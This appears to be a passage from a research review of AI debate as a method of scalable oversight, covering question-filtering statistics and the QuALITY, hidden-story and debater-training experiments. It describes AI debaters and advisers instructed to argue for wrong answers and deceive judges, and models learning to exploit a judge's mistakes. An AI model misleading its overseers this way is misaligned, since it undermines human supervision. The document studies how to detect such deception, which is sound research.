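Experimenters can also filter on the debaters' performance. One reason is that if the debater model can't solve a problem, it may defend the right answer badly, and experimenters will learn little about the protocol. But if they keep only the problems that the debater solves every time, they lose the cases where a strong model is confidently wrong, which are among the most important for supervision to catch.

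The opposite filter is more useful for experiments on training. Experimenters look for problems that the model sometimes gets wrong, because training it to win debates cannot improve its answers if it already solves every problem.

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training method, reported how it selected questions this way. It took them from programming problems, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted each question eight times, and the group kept questions on which its accuracy was above 5 percent and no higher than 60 percent, which means between one and four right answers. The main experiment used 28 such questions.

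For each question, the group generated 50 solutions and had a weaker model judge them, with or without a critic's objections. It then measured how often the judge's preferred solutions were correct. This procedure approximates training, which would also favour whatever the judge rewards, but takes less compute. Adding a critic generally raised the accuracy of the selected solutions.

Regression to the mean should have little effect on this comparison. The starting accuracy comes from the 50 solutions, and the conditions with and without a critic draw on the same ones. Filtering on eight attempts is also fairly reliable. If the true success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, questions with one to four right answers out of eight would average 31 percent correct in the filtering attempts and 35 percent in new ones.

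The filter matters more for interpreting the average gain. Picking one solution out of 50 cannot change accuracy when all 50 are right or all 50 are wrong, so including those questions would pull the average gain towards zero. Suppose a fifth of a dataset passed the filter, and the model always solved or always failed each of the other questions. A gain of 20 points on the filtered questions would then be a gain of 4 points on the whole dataset.

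The upper limit of 60 percent matters too, because it excludes questions that the model usually gets right, where its accuracy has further to fall. Arcadia Alignment checked for this with 30 more questions, chosen at random from those that the model solved at least once but not every time in 50 attempts. The general pattern was the same, although letting the solver reply to the critic helped more on the visual puzzles than it had before. This makes it less likely that the 60 percent limit produced the main result, but it does not show how large the effect would be on a complete dataset.

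Kenton, Janzer and colleagues do not report filtering questions by how well the judge or the debaters did on them. They used a private set of maths problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, and split it at random into equal halves for training and validation. The judge model could solve about 66 percent of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that rate and soon passed it, so the problems left room for improvement without a filter.

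At its best point, debate training reached 74.7 percent accuracy on the validation problems, compared with 72.6 percent when the judge saw the solution but no critique and 77.3 percent when the model trained on the correct answers. Without critiques, accuracy later fell as the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, but under debate it stayed close to its peak.

These problems include ones that the model could already solve, so the accuracy figures reflect any harm that training did to its answers. However, for each training run, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues chose the point with the best validation results and then used the same results to estimate accuracy there. All three peak figures are therefore probably a little high, since a peak is partly luck. Debate might benefit slightly more than the version without a critic, because its accuracy stays near the peak for longer, leaving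 more points where chance could produce a high result. They consider it more important that accuracy held up for longer under debate, and that finding does not depend on choosing a peak.

Another group trained debaters on competition problems from the MATH dataset, using only the top two of its five difficulty levels. The levels come with the dataset, so this filter does not select for questions that a particular judge got wrong by bad luck. However, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues observe that the starting model had already nearly mastered the task. They think this is why the group weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or pieces of words). Such a limit creates room for improvement without discarding questions, but some of the improvement may come from learning to work within the limit.

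Elasky and colleagues chose the hardest suitable datasets they could find and did not select questions by whether a model had failed them. They sampled 1,000 programming problems at random and kept the 976 that did not time out. They also used all 120 puzzles in the evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test. They dropped questions on which a model repeatedly exceeded its output limit, which were fewer than 5 percent of any dataset. Hard problems may produce long answers more often, so this could have removed a few of the hardest questions. But they compared protocols only on questions with valid results under all of them, so any exclusion applied to every protocol.

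### Ways to repair the comparison

The easiest fix is to run the naive judge again on the kept questions and discard the score it got during filtering. With human judges, the new baseline needs new people, because someone who has already seen a question may have thought about it since or looked up the answer.

If the experimenters have already run the judge several times on every question, they can split the runs, perhaps using the first five to choose questions and the other five to estimate the baseline. Then no unlucky answer can affect both the selection and the score. *WinoGrande* (2019) followed a similar rule. It used 6,000 of its roughly 53,000 problems to prepare the filtering model and left them out of the final dataset.

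Splitting the runs does not address stable errors, which require a different judge. Phang and colleagues recommend testing on a wide range of models and not using the filtering model to measure how hard the questions are. They also suggest combining several models into one filter so that no single model's errors dominate. This takes more computation and would still favour questions on which people disagree.

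Questions chosen because one judge failed them tend to be less difficult for a different judge. Shanks explains that when scores are in standard deviations from the mean, the expected score on one measure is the score on the other multiplied by the correlation between the two measures. If two judges' scores across questions have a correlation of 0.5, a question that is two standard deviations harder than average for the filtering judge will be, on average, one standard deviation harder than average for the other.

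Questions filtered with a weaker model may still be hard enough. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with a much weaker model than RoBERTa, RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 13.7 points, to 78.9 percent. Human accuracy fell by 5.8 points, compared with 10.3 points when RoBERTa did the filtering.

None of these steps brings back the questions that the judge got right. To include them, the experimenters have to run debates on the whole dataset, or at least on a random sample of the questions they removed. They can then weight the results for the kept and removed questions by each group's share of the dataset. In the third example, the failed questions are 30 percent of the dataset and gain 40 points, while the other 70 percent lose 15 points. The overall gain is 0.3 × 40 − 0.7 × 15, or 1.5 points.

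The sample of removed questions has to be fairly large. If the experimenters ran debates on 100 of the 700, the standard error of the overall gain would be at least 2.5 points, so they could tell that the gain was far below 40 but not whether debate had helped or harmed the judge. Running debates on all 700 would eliminate the sampling error from the removed questions, but filtering would then save no debates.

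## The 2022 debates between human writers: two rules for choosing the wrong answer

In 2022, a group of researchers, most of whom had helped build QuALITY, ran two debate experiments on its questions, in which some people wrote arguments and others judged them. Neither experiment found that arguments made the judges more accurate. In the first, the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues used two rules for choosing the wrong answer and reported results for each.

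### One argument for each answer

Parrish and colleagues hired 14 experienced freelance writers. Each writer read the whole text and argued for one of two answers in at most 500 characters, adding one to three snippets (quotations of up to 250 characters). Nobody told the writers which answer was marked as right. They earned 10 cents each time a judge accepted a right answer they had defended and 50 cents for a wrong one, since wrong answers are harder to defend. The writers on the two sides worked separately, so neither replied to the other.

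The 194 judges were online workers who had passed a short reading test. They could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked. They then had 90 seconds with the full text and another 30 seconds to choose an answer. Unlike in the hidden-text setup, a judge could ignore the writers and search the story for keywords.

Judges worked in three conditions:

- **Passage:** the text alone.
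- **Snippets:** the text and both writers' quotations.
- **Arguments:** the text, the quotations and both written arguments.

Three judges answered each question in each condition, and no judge saw the same question in two conditions. No condition used naive judges, since even those in the passage condition had 90 seconds to look for the answer. The snippets condition also partly resembles a debate, because the quotations came from writers who were trying to win, so judges already had each side's chosen evidence. Comparing the arguments and snippets conditions therefore tests only what the writers' own words added.

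### Two ways to find a tempting wrong answer

A wrong option qualified under the timed rule if at least three of the five timed readers chose it. It qualified under the untimed rule if more than half of the untimed readers named it the best distractor. Parrish and colleagues dropped questions on which no wrong option met either rule. The wrong answer met both rules on about half of the questions they kept.

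The timed rule is based on mistakes that people made, and the untimed rule on opinions about which wrong answer would tempt someone else. The timed rule is also less likely to be met by chance. If five readers guessed among four options, some wrong option would get at least three votes about 31 percent of the time. Random votes for the best distractor would produce a majority at least twice as often.

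A wrong option that fooled three of five timed readers also puts its question in the hard subset automatically. The untimed rule has no such effect, and a question could meet it even if all five timed readers had answered correctly. One would therefore expect the timed rule to produce the harder questions, but the judges' accuracy, in percent, went the other way:

| Rule met by the wrong answer | Passage | Snippets | Arguments | Arguments minus passage | Arguments minus snippets |
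|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 68.0 | 73.3 | 71.7 | +3.7 | −1.6 |
| Timed only | 70.2 | 74.0 | 71.2 | +1.0 | −2.8 |
| Untimed only | 62.5 | 72.3 | 67.7 | +5.2 | −4.6 |

Arguments improved on the passage alone by 1.0 to 5.2 points, depending on the rule for choosing the wrong answer. Two teams using the same stories, writers and judges could therefore have reported very different benefits if they had used different rules. Arguments did worse than snippets under every rule.

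### How much of this is chance?

The released data cover 1,472 questions, with 4,416 judgments per condition. If half of the questions met both rules, a quarter met only the first, a quarter met only the second, and all judgments were independent, the difference between two conditions would have a standard error of about 2 points in each single-rule group. The 5.2-point gain would then be about 2.5 standard errors, and the 1.0-point gain about half a standard error.

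The two gains differ by 4.2 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 2.8, so chance could easily have produced it. The difference therefore does not establish that the rule changed how much the arguments helped.

The overall pattern is more certain. With the groups pooled in those proportions, judges with arguments beat judges with the passage alone by about 3.4 points and trailed judges with snippets by about 2.7, each with a standard error of about 1. Those standard errors assume independent answers and are probably too small, because each judge answered dozens of questions and some judges were much better than others. Still, the figures weakly suggest that the arguments did slight harm once the judge had the snippets. Parrish and colleagues more cautiously concluded that snippets helped and that arguments had no clear effect.

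Survey answers from 91 of the judges fit this reading. When snippets were available, judges who said they read them had been more accurate than those who didn't. Whether judges said they read the arguments made no significant difference to their accuracy. Twenty-one judges reported ignoring the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

Some judges may also have been counting evidence instead of weighing it. In the arguments condition, each additional snippet raised the rate at which judges chose an answer by 4.2 points relative to the passage condition. Ten more words of argument raised it by 1.2 points.

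### The wrong answers that fooled timed readers

In the passage condition, wrong answers that had fooled timed readers fooled judges least often, even though this condition nearly repeats QuALITY's timed task. Judges were right 70.2 percent of the time when the wrong answer met only the timed rule and 62.5 percent when it met only the untimed rule. Parrish and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation.

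Chance could explain the 7.7-point gap, but it isn't the most likely explanation. The two groups contain different questions, and judges who answer the same question tend to make the same mistake, so the standard error is larger than it would be for independent judgments. If each group held a quarter of the questions and the three judges on each question always agreed, which is the worst case, the standard error would be about 3.5 points. The gap is more than twice that, although the evidence would be weaker if the untimed-only group were much smaller. The groups come in the same order in all three conditions, but because the conditions used the same questions, this adds less evidence than three independent results would.

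We need to explain why the timed rule's wrong answers lost so much of their appeal and why they ended up weaker than the untimed rule's.

Regression to the mean accounts for some of the loss. On every question that met the timed rule, at least 60 percent of timed readers had chosen the wrong option, and some of them did so by chance. New judges who had only the passage got about 30 percent of the questions that met only the timed rule wrong, and 32 percent of those that met both rules.

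A rough calculation suggests that the votes did not reflect luck alone. Pang and colleagues reported that timed readers chose the right answer 48.2 percent of the time, so the three wrong options drew about 17 percent each on average. If the votes had been only luck, the chosen wrong option would also draw about 17 percent of new readers. Removing the other two wrong options would then leave 48 out of every 65 readers correct, or about 74 percent.

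But the votes were presumably not pure noise. If their reliability was 5/9, as in the earlier invented example with five timed readers, an option with three votes out of five would attract 17 + 5/9 × (60 − 17), or about 41 percent, of new timed readers. If the others divided among the remaining options in the usual proportions, about 34 percent would choose the right answer. With only those two options left, judges would be right about 46 percent of the time, far below the 70.2 percent that they scored. Unless the timed votes were almost pure noise, the new task must have been easier.

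The judges' task was easier than that of QuALITY's timed readers in at least two ways. Judges had 90 seconds with the text instead of 40, plus a longer period afterwards in which to choose. They also had two options instead of four, so they had fewer words to search for, as Parrish and colleagues point out. The number of options may have mattered more than the time, because extra time made very little difference in a pilot with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. It helped most in the passage condition, though, and the pilot did not test a limit as short as QuALITY's.

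The researchers ran the passage condition again instead of using the old timed votes as their baseline. On questions that met the timed rule, they measured a gain from arguments of between 1.0 and 3.7 points. With the old votes, baseline accuracy on those questions would have been at most 40 percent, and arguments would have appeared to add more than 31 points.

Regression to the mean can't explain the order of the two rules. At least three of the five timed readers had chosen each timed-only wrong answer, and at most two had chosen each untimed-only one. If those votes were all luck, new judges should find the two groups equally tempting. If the votes carried any information about the new task, new judges should still find the timed-only answers more tempting, other things being equal. Neither case would reverse the order. The longer time limit and the missing options don't explain the reversal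 either, unless they helped much more on one group than on the other.

They may have done so if the timed-only questions had answers that were hard to find but easy to judge. A timed reader who never finds the right paragraph picks whatever sounds plausible. If careful readers did not rate that option as the most tempting, the text may clearly contradict it, and a judge with more time and fewer options has a better chance of seeing this. An option that tempts people who know the story probably has some support in the text, so it is harder to rule out by skimming. Snippets raised accuracy by 9.8 points on the untimed-only questions and by 3.8 on the timed-only ones, which would make sense if the untimed-only questions needed closer attention to particular lines.

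However, this explanation predicts that wrong answers meeting both rules should be at least as hard to reject as those meeting only the untimed rule. With the passage alone, judges did 5.5 points better on the answers meeting both rules, so the explanation accounts for at most part of the result.

Parrish and colleagues considered whether the untimed rule had picked wrong answers that were easier to argue for. They thought this unlikely, because the gap between the rules was largest when judges saw only the passage, without the arguments.

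Wrong answers chosen by votes for best distractor were no easier to reject than those chosen by counting timed readers' mistakes. This is mildly reassuring for later experimenters, given that the votes are noisy.

### Adding a round of replies

Bowman (2022), one of the researchers, wrote in *A Small Negative Result on Debate* that the single-turn result was only a very slight reason to think debate is hard to use in practice. Bowman said the group would next let debaters rebut each other. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the original debate proposal, replied that debates with several turns could probably handle these questions, and that if they could not, it would be a significant finding about debate or human reasoning.

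*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a second round to the single-turn study, reusing its questions, wrong answers and opening arguments. New writers attacked the existing arguments and could add further quotations. In a sample the researchers checked, 90 percent of the replies on the honest side and 85 percent on the dishonest side clearly addressed the argument they were meant to answer.

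The judges were also chosen more carefully. Thirty-two freelancers took part in a pilot, and the 16 who performed best after seeing the text went on to the main experiment. They made two judgments per question, the first with the opening material and the second with the replies as well. For each judgment, they had five minutes and access to the text. In the comparison condition, judges saw snippets without arguments. The experiment had no passage-only condition because the first study had already found that snippets helped.

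Judges marked their confidence on a seven-point slider whose midpoint meant abstaining. Under the first payment scheme, abstaining paid best for a judge who was less than 60 percent sure. The second scheme raised that threshold to 75 percent. The table gives the percentage of right and wrong answers, with abstentions making up the rest. The last column compares accuracy excluding abstentions.

| Threshold for answering | Judgment | Snippets: right / wrong | Arguments: right / wrong | Arguments minus snippets, abstentions excluded |
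|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure | First | 74.8 / 17.1 | 72.8 / 20.4 | −3.3 |
| 60% sure | Second | 74.8 / 17.5 | 72.2 / 20.7 | −3.3 |
| 75% sure | First | 63.3 / 13.7 | 60.6 / 13.3 | −0.2 |
| 75% sure | Second | 66.7 / 13.7 | 64.7 / 13.3 | 0.0 |

When Parrish and colleagues excluded abstentions, they found no significant effect of arguments, the second round or the payment scheme. Under the 75 percent threshold, judges gave more right answers in the second round than in the first, whether or not they had arguments.

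The study could have missed a modest effect. One of its reported test statistics has 12 error degrees of freedom, which in this design corresponds to 13 judges. With so few judges, the study could detect a benefit only if it was fairly consistent across them. But the estimates show no sign of a benefit, and three of the four are negative.

### Could the questions explain the null results?

The two studies used the same questions, so the second is not an independent check on the choice of questions. Any peculiarity in the first set of wrong answers carried over to the second study.

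The rule for choosing the wrong answer probably doesn't explain why arguments failed to beat snippets. Arguments did worse than snippets in all three groups of the single-turn study, so changing the mix of those groups would not have put arguments ahead. A ceiling effect is also unlikely, because judges with snippets scored about 73 percent, whereas careful readers in QuALITY matched the marked answer on 89 percent of hard questions, even with four options.

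Questions with no clear answer are a better candidate. When Parrish and colleagues reread the arguments for four of the texts, they found two broad kinds of question. For some, one answer was plainly right, and the writer defending the other had to quote out of context or lie. For others, such as questions about a story's mood, both answers could be right, but one was better or more complete. They suspected that this second kind made reading comprehension an especially difficult subject for debate.

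Beth Barnes, who had run earlier debate experiments on a short story, described a related problem in a reply to Bowman. When debaters disagreed about an implied meaning, they often could not say what in the text had convinced them, so they could not put it into an argument. Another commenter asked whether good arguments on both sides meant that the question was bad. Bowman answered that one argument was usually quite misleading, and that careful readers got most of the questions right.

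Wrongly marked answers alone could not have produced these results, because at any plausible rate they would reduce a gain but not eliminate it. Debatable questions could hide more of a gain if arguments helped judges on clear questions but misled them on debatable ones, because the two effects might cancel. Testing this would require judges' accuracy on each kind of question separately.

When Michael and colleagues later got a positive result with QuALITY, they attributed the difference from the 2022 result mainly to the design of their debates. Their judges could question the debaters and prolong the debate, and saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Michael and colleagues suspected that the 2022 judges paid little attention to the arguments because they had learned enough from skimming the story for 90 seconds. They described the differences in how they sampled questions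 as minor, but they had required every untimed reader to agree on the answer, which should have removed many debatable questions. Because the filter and the design changed together, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

The baselines also differed. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, which uses a single adviser, while the 2022 studies compared arguments with quotations that both sides had already selected. The results do not directly conflict, because debate could beat a single adviser and still add nothing to a good set of quotations from each side.

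In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found a similar null result on different questions. They gave 192 people two-option questions that required specialist knowledge, chosen so that a 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 75 percent correctly. All participants could talk to the model, and half first read its arguments for both answers. As in the single-turn study, the arguments did not respond to each other.

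Reading both arguments gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on the questions that the model had got wrong, which were only a quarter of the set. If Recchia and colleagues had kept only those questions, the same arguments would have appeared to help.

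## The hidden-story debates of 2023 and 2024

After the null results of 2022, Michael and colleagues switched to the hidden-text setup. Khan and colleagues used the same setup in 2024, with AI models as debaters and both people and models as judges. In both experiments, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy if the debaters were skilled. Both groups chose questions by stricter rules than the 2022 studies did, which affects what the results mean.

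### The filters side by side

| Rule | 2023 experiment | 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Science fiction from Project Gutenberg | Science fiction from Project Gutenberg |
| Timed readers | Most got the question wrong | Most got the question wrong |
| Untimed readers | All got it right | All got it right |
| Clarity | No separate rule stated | All untimed readers called it answerable and unambiguous |
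| Context needed | More than a sentence or two | Average rating of at least 1.5 out of 4 |
| Writer's answer | No separate rule stated | Same as the final marked answer |
| Wrong option | Best distractor | Best distractor |
| Human judges | Each judge saw one question per story | One question per story, new to all judges; no "all of the above" or similar options |

Together, the rules about timed and untimed readers select questions that most people got wrong after skimming the story and everyone got right after reading it carefully. These tend to be questions where a partial view of the story misleads people and the full text settles the answer. They suit debate because an honest debater can supply what the partial view leaves out.

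The context rule may reduce debate's measured advantage over consultancy. If one sentence settles a question, an honest debater will quote it and win, while a dishonest adviser will leave it out. Debate should have a large advantage on such questions, but Michael and colleagues deliberately removed them. Some probably stayed in because the context ratings are noisy.

Two of the extra rules in the 2024 experiment probably changed little. Readers rarely called a finished QuALITY question unclear, and the writer's answer differed from the marked one on only about 4 percent of questions. The rule about stories was more restrictive. A person who has judged one debate about a story knows part of the plot, so Khan and colleagues could use each story only once with human judges. They used 691 questions with model judges but had only 200 for people. Seven pilot rounds used 144 of those, and the final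 test used 47.

### What the judges scored

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University to serve as both debaters and judges, including 12 undergraduates on the debate team. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. An adviser in consultancy could write 1,500, including up to 500 of quotation. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and then either stopped or accepted a small penalty to continue. The group also ran debates and consultancies with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters.

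Khan and colleagues used three rounds and limited each transcript to 900 words. For each turn in the main test, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 arguments, and a second copy without access to the story picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. Twenty-one people made 953 judgments. Some of them could question the debaters between rounds, but this did not change their accuracy in debates.

The table gives accuracy in percent and advantages in percentage points.

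| Experiment | Naive judge | Consultancy | Debate | Advantage over naive judge | Advantage over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, human debaters, human judges | Not measured | 74 | 84 | – | 10 |
| 2023, AI debaters, human judges | Not measured | 80 | 78 | – | −2 |
| 2024, AI debaters, human judges | 60 | 78 | 88 | 28 | 10 |
| 2024, AI debaters, model judge | 48 | 54 | 76 | 28 | 22 |

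The 10-point advantage in the first row comes from 154 debates and 96 consultancies and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues sometimes ran several debates on one question, so the 154 debates cover roughly 107 questions. They also added consultancy months after the debates began, with a somewhat different mix of judges. The difference was still barely significant when they controlled for who was judging (p = 0.049).

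The human result from 2024 looks stronger, but its 953 judgments cover only 47 questions. If two judgments of the same question correlate at 0.2, the roughly 480 debate judgments carry about as much information as 170 independent ones. The 10-point advantage would then be about 2.5 standard errors. The pilot rounds, which used other questions chosen by the same rules, make chance a less likely explanation. Debate beat consultancy in every round that included both protocols, and accuracy with debate stayed between 86 and 92 percent when the judge only read the transcript.

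The human naive score of 60 percent is less certain. Khan and colleagues measured it after the main test, on 24 other questions, so the 28-point advantage compares scores on two different sets. If question difficulty had a standard deviation of 25 points, sampling only 24 questions would give the naive score a standard error of about 5 points. That is too small to cast doubt on the conclusion that debate helped, but it makes the size of the gain uncertain.

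Michael and colleagues did not test naive judges, but they recorded the probability each judge gave each answer before the first argument. These probabilities were between 45 and 55 percent in 91 percent of debates, and between 35 and 65 percent in 97 percent. The judges evidently felt that they were guessing, but people who feel this way may still guess better than chance, as naive judges' 60 percent accuracy in the later experiment suggests. Debate's advantage over a naive judge in the 2023 experiment was therefore probably between 24 and 34 percentage points.

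### The model judge that agreed with nearly everyone

Debate's largest advantage over consultancy in the table, 22 points, was with the model judge. This judge scored 92.5 percent when it had the full story. Debate therefore closed about 60 percent of the gap between the naive judge and the expert judge, while consultancy closed about 13 percent.

Much of the weakness of consultancy here comes from the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael point out that it agreed with the strongest advisers more than 90 percent of the time. Half of the advisers are dishonest, so a judge who agrees that often must make many mistakes. At best, it agrees with every honest adviser, and all of its disagreements fall on dishonest ones. If it agrees with a share *g* of all advisers, where *g* is at least one half, then:

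highest possible consultancy accuracy = 1.5 − *g*

With *g* at 0.9, the score cannot exceed 60 percent, whatever the questions are. Different wrong answers could have raised the score of 54 only by making the judge agree less often. The 10-point advantage with human judges is a better guide to what a second debater adds.

### Concessions and the case for the best distractor

Khan and colleagues chose the best distractor to make the models less likely to concede. Developers train chat models to be honest, and such models often give up when they have to defend a wrong answer. A typical story was about 7,000 tokens long and usually contained several lines that seemed to support the best distractor. Because the models could quote these lines, they rarely refused to argue. Concessions were harder to prevent on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, where a wrong answer often has no such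 support.

Concessions by the dishonest side can be mistaken for progress because they make judges more accurate. When Khan and colleagues gave that side its own instructions, with tips on how to deceive, accuracy improved. They found in the transcripts that the debater was often admitting that its answer was wrong. A small change to the adviser's instructions also caused concessions on a further 3 percent of all questions. Khan and colleagues therefore gave both sides the same instructions and chose between versions by how often a debater won when it argued each side in turn. This measure penalises concessions because a debater that concedes loses.

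Concessions affect debate and consultancy differently. Suppose that a dishonest debater or adviser concedes on a share *k* of questions, and the judge always notices. Debate accuracy then rises from *a*, its value without concessions, to *a* + *k*(1 − *a*). In consultancy, only half the advisers are dishonest and can concede, so accuracy rises by *k*(1 − *d*) ÷ 2, where *d* is the judge's accuracy with dishonest advisers when there are no concessions.

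In the human debates of 2023, judges were right 84 percent of the time with debate and 60 percent with dishonest advisers. If a tenth of the dishonest speakers had conceded, accuracy would have risen by 1.6 points for debate and 2.0 points for consultancy overall. If all of them had, debate would have reached 100 percent and consultancy about 94. Concessions would therefore have inflated debate's advantage over the naive judge but shrunk its advantage over consultancy from 10 points to as little as 6.

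### How a tempting wrong answer changes the gap

A tempting wrong answer can lower scores more in consultancy than in debate, because it mostly affects the half of consultancies where the adviser is dishonest. In the invented example of Oda's radio, consultancy scored 95 percent and debate 97 when the wrong answer was absurd. The 95 might be an average of 96 percent with honest advisers and 94 with dishonest ones.

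When the wrong answer was the best distractor, dishonest human advisers in the 2023 experiment fooled the judge 40 percent of the time. Judges in consultancy were right 74 percent of the time overall, which implies about 88 percent with honest advisers if honest and dishonest advisers were equally common. Using the best distractor instead of the absurd answer lowered accuracy by 34 points with dishonest advisers but by only 8 with honest ones. Accuracy in debate fell by 13 points, to 84 percent, and debate's advantage over consultancy grew to 10 points.

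One question from the 2023 experiment shows how this can happen. In the story *The Cool War*, a Soviet spy named Pashkov sells weapons to some Cubans. The marked answer is that he wants to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the best distractor is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. The dishonest side can quote a very good line from the story, where Pashkov tells the buyers, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States."

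In the debate, the judge's confidence in the right answer fell from 50 to 30 percent after the opening statements. The honest debater then quoted a later passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and the judge finished at 99 percent. In the consultancy, the dishonest adviser had no reason to mention the invoice, and the judge did not reach the right answer. Michael and colleagues picked this pair for the contrast, so we can't infer from it how common the pattern is.

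They found that in 52 percent of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. Khan and colleagues put 74 percent of their consultancy errors in the same category. In debate, the most common problem in both experiments was that the honest debater had overlooked or misused good evidence. This accounted for 46 percent of debate errors in the first experiment and 67 percent in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

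However, a more tempting wrong answer does not always widen the gap. If the story supports both answers equally well, the honest debater has no decisive quote, and judges will score about 50 percent under either protocol. The gap should therefore be small when the wrong answer is absurd, larger when it is tempting but refutable, and small again when it is as well supported as the right one. The 2023 and 2024 filters favour the middle case by using the best distractor, but only on questions where careful readers all rejected it.

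This prediction is untested, since neither group ran the same questions with a different wrong option. Debate is meant for cases where a persuasive falsehood has a good rebuttal, so an experiment must include such cases to test it. But the 10-point advantage applies to questions selected to contain them, and it would probably be smaller on a random sample.

### A tempting answer needs a capable liar

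When Michael and colleagues replaced the human advisers with GPT-4, judges answered correctly more often with dishonest advisers (87 percent) than with honest ones (74 percent). The questions had passed the same filters and the wrong answers were still the best distractors, but GPT-4 could not use them well.

Judges learned to exploit this. In feedback sessions, they advised each other to ask the model for a summary of the whole story or for its view of the other answer, because a model defending the wrong answer would often give itself away. Such slips are concessions too, although the model never says outright that its answer is wrong. An honest model made no such slips, so the judge could never be sure that it wasn't lying more skillfully.

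With only 76 AI consultancies, the difference between 87 and 74 percent is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be luck. Judges were right 87 percent of the time against dishonest AI advisers and 60 percent against dishonest people, a difference of about three standard errors, which is less likely to be luck.

Consultancy with AI advisers scored 80 percent, and debate between AI debaters did no better. This is probably because GPT-4 seldom deceived anyone, which left little for an opponent to expose, rather than because a second debater adds nothing. GPT-4 also argued the honest side weakly, because it often repeated itself and quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did.

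The AI debaters of 2024 restored the 10-point advantage with human judges. They were newer models with instructions refined to prevent concessions, and they had 16 attempts at every argument. The difference between −2 and 10 points is only about one and a half standard errors, but it fits the other evidence. As Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments, their model judge became less accurate with consultancy and more accurate with debate. An experimenter who picks a tempting wrong answer therefore also needs to check that the dishonest side can argue for it, which is simple to do by measuring judges' accuracy with dishonest advisers.

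### Two experiments with looser filters

Two other groups used QuALITY to train debaters, and both needed more questions than the strictest filters would leave. In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan describes training on 1,586 questions and testing on 500. For each question, fewer than half of the timed readers had answered correctly, and an untimed reader had confirmed the writer's answer. The wrong option was the most plausible distractor based on both untimed readers' votes and timed readers' mistakes, much as in the 2022 studies.

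Some of the texts were nonfiction. One sample question asks for the most foolproof way for a president to conduct an affair, and the wrong option is "Get his wife's permission, and the rest does not matter." Most people could probably reject that option without reading the article.

The naive judge, a version of Claude 2, scored about 67 percent, compared with 48 percent for the model in the 2024 experiment. Weaker distractors, general knowledge and exposure to the texts in training could all have contributed to the difference. The arguments could therefore add at most 33 points, and before training they added about 6. Radhakrishnan then trained the debater to persuade the judge and the judge to find the marked answer. Accuracy rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent, almost 11 points above that of a naive judge trained on the same questions.

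Neither debater saw the other's argument, so this experiment was closer to double consultancy than to debate. It also had no single-adviser condition for comparison. It shows that a judge can learn from a pair of opposing statements, but not that the exchange between debaters matters.

Arnesen and colleagues measured this more directly. They took their questions from the hard subset, used the best distractor as the wrong answer, and list no further conditions on readers' agreement or the amount of context. They dropped questions whose stories had appeared in the training transcripts, which left 433 questions for testing. The judge in the earlier experiment had been overly agreeable, so they trained GPT-4-Turbo as a judge on human judgments from the 2023 and 2024 experiments.

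Averaged over several stages of the debaters' training, accuracy was 68 percent with a single adviser and 77 percent with debate. Two intermediate protocols break up the 9-point gap:

- **Scoring an adviser for each answer separately and combining the scores** gave 72 percent, which accounts for 4 points.
- **Showing the judge both advisers' arguments together** (double consultancy) gave 75 percent, which adds 3 points.
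- **Letting each side see and answer the other's arguments** (debate) gave 77 percent, which adds the last 2.

Single-turn debates, in which neither debater could reply, helped the judge about as much as two-turn debates. This suggests that a tempting wrong answer mainly hurts protocols in which the judge hears only one side. In a debate, the honest side can show the judge the missing passage without replying. However, the debaters were small models with 8 billion parameters, and stronger ones might make better use of a reply.

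Training debaters to win raised judge accuracy by 4 points, while training advisers to persuade had no such effect. The final debate scores in both training experiments are close to the 76 percent that Khan and colleagues reported for their model judge. The filters may still have made a difference, because the judges and debaters also differed between experiments, and no group tested the same judges and debaters under both strict and loose filters.

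### Bad questions that passed the filters

Michael and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 92.5 percent because some of the questions were bad. Those questions got through partly because 59 percent of the full set came from the part of QuALITY with only three untimed readers. If 80 percent of careful readers would choose the marked answer, three readers will all choose it 51 percent of the time, and five will do so 33 percent of the time.

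These questions probably made debate look slightly worse compared with consultancy. They contributed to 13 percent of the mistakes in human debates and 4 percent of those in human consultancies, or about three debates and one consultancy. Without those four cases, debate would have scored 86 percent and consultancy 75, increasing debate's advantage by about a point. This correction is rough because judges may also have chosen the marked answer by luck on some bad questions.

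### From unanimous questions to contested ones

People disagree about many of the questions they might want a debate to help with. The hidden-story experiments deliberately excluded such questions, and their judges started with almost no opinion. Michael and colleagues say that they did not test judges with strong existing views, and that debate might work differently on political or ethical questions.

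When careful readers agree, a judge who disagrees with them is usually missing something that a debater can supply. On a contested question, people may know all the same facts and still disagree about how much each one matters. No passage will settle that disagreement, so the strongest reason to expect debate to beat consultancy doesn't apply. Sometimes the right answer also depends on who is asking. Michael and colleagues note that in ordinary use a debater would have to learn about the user's situation and values, which creates new opportunities for manipulation.

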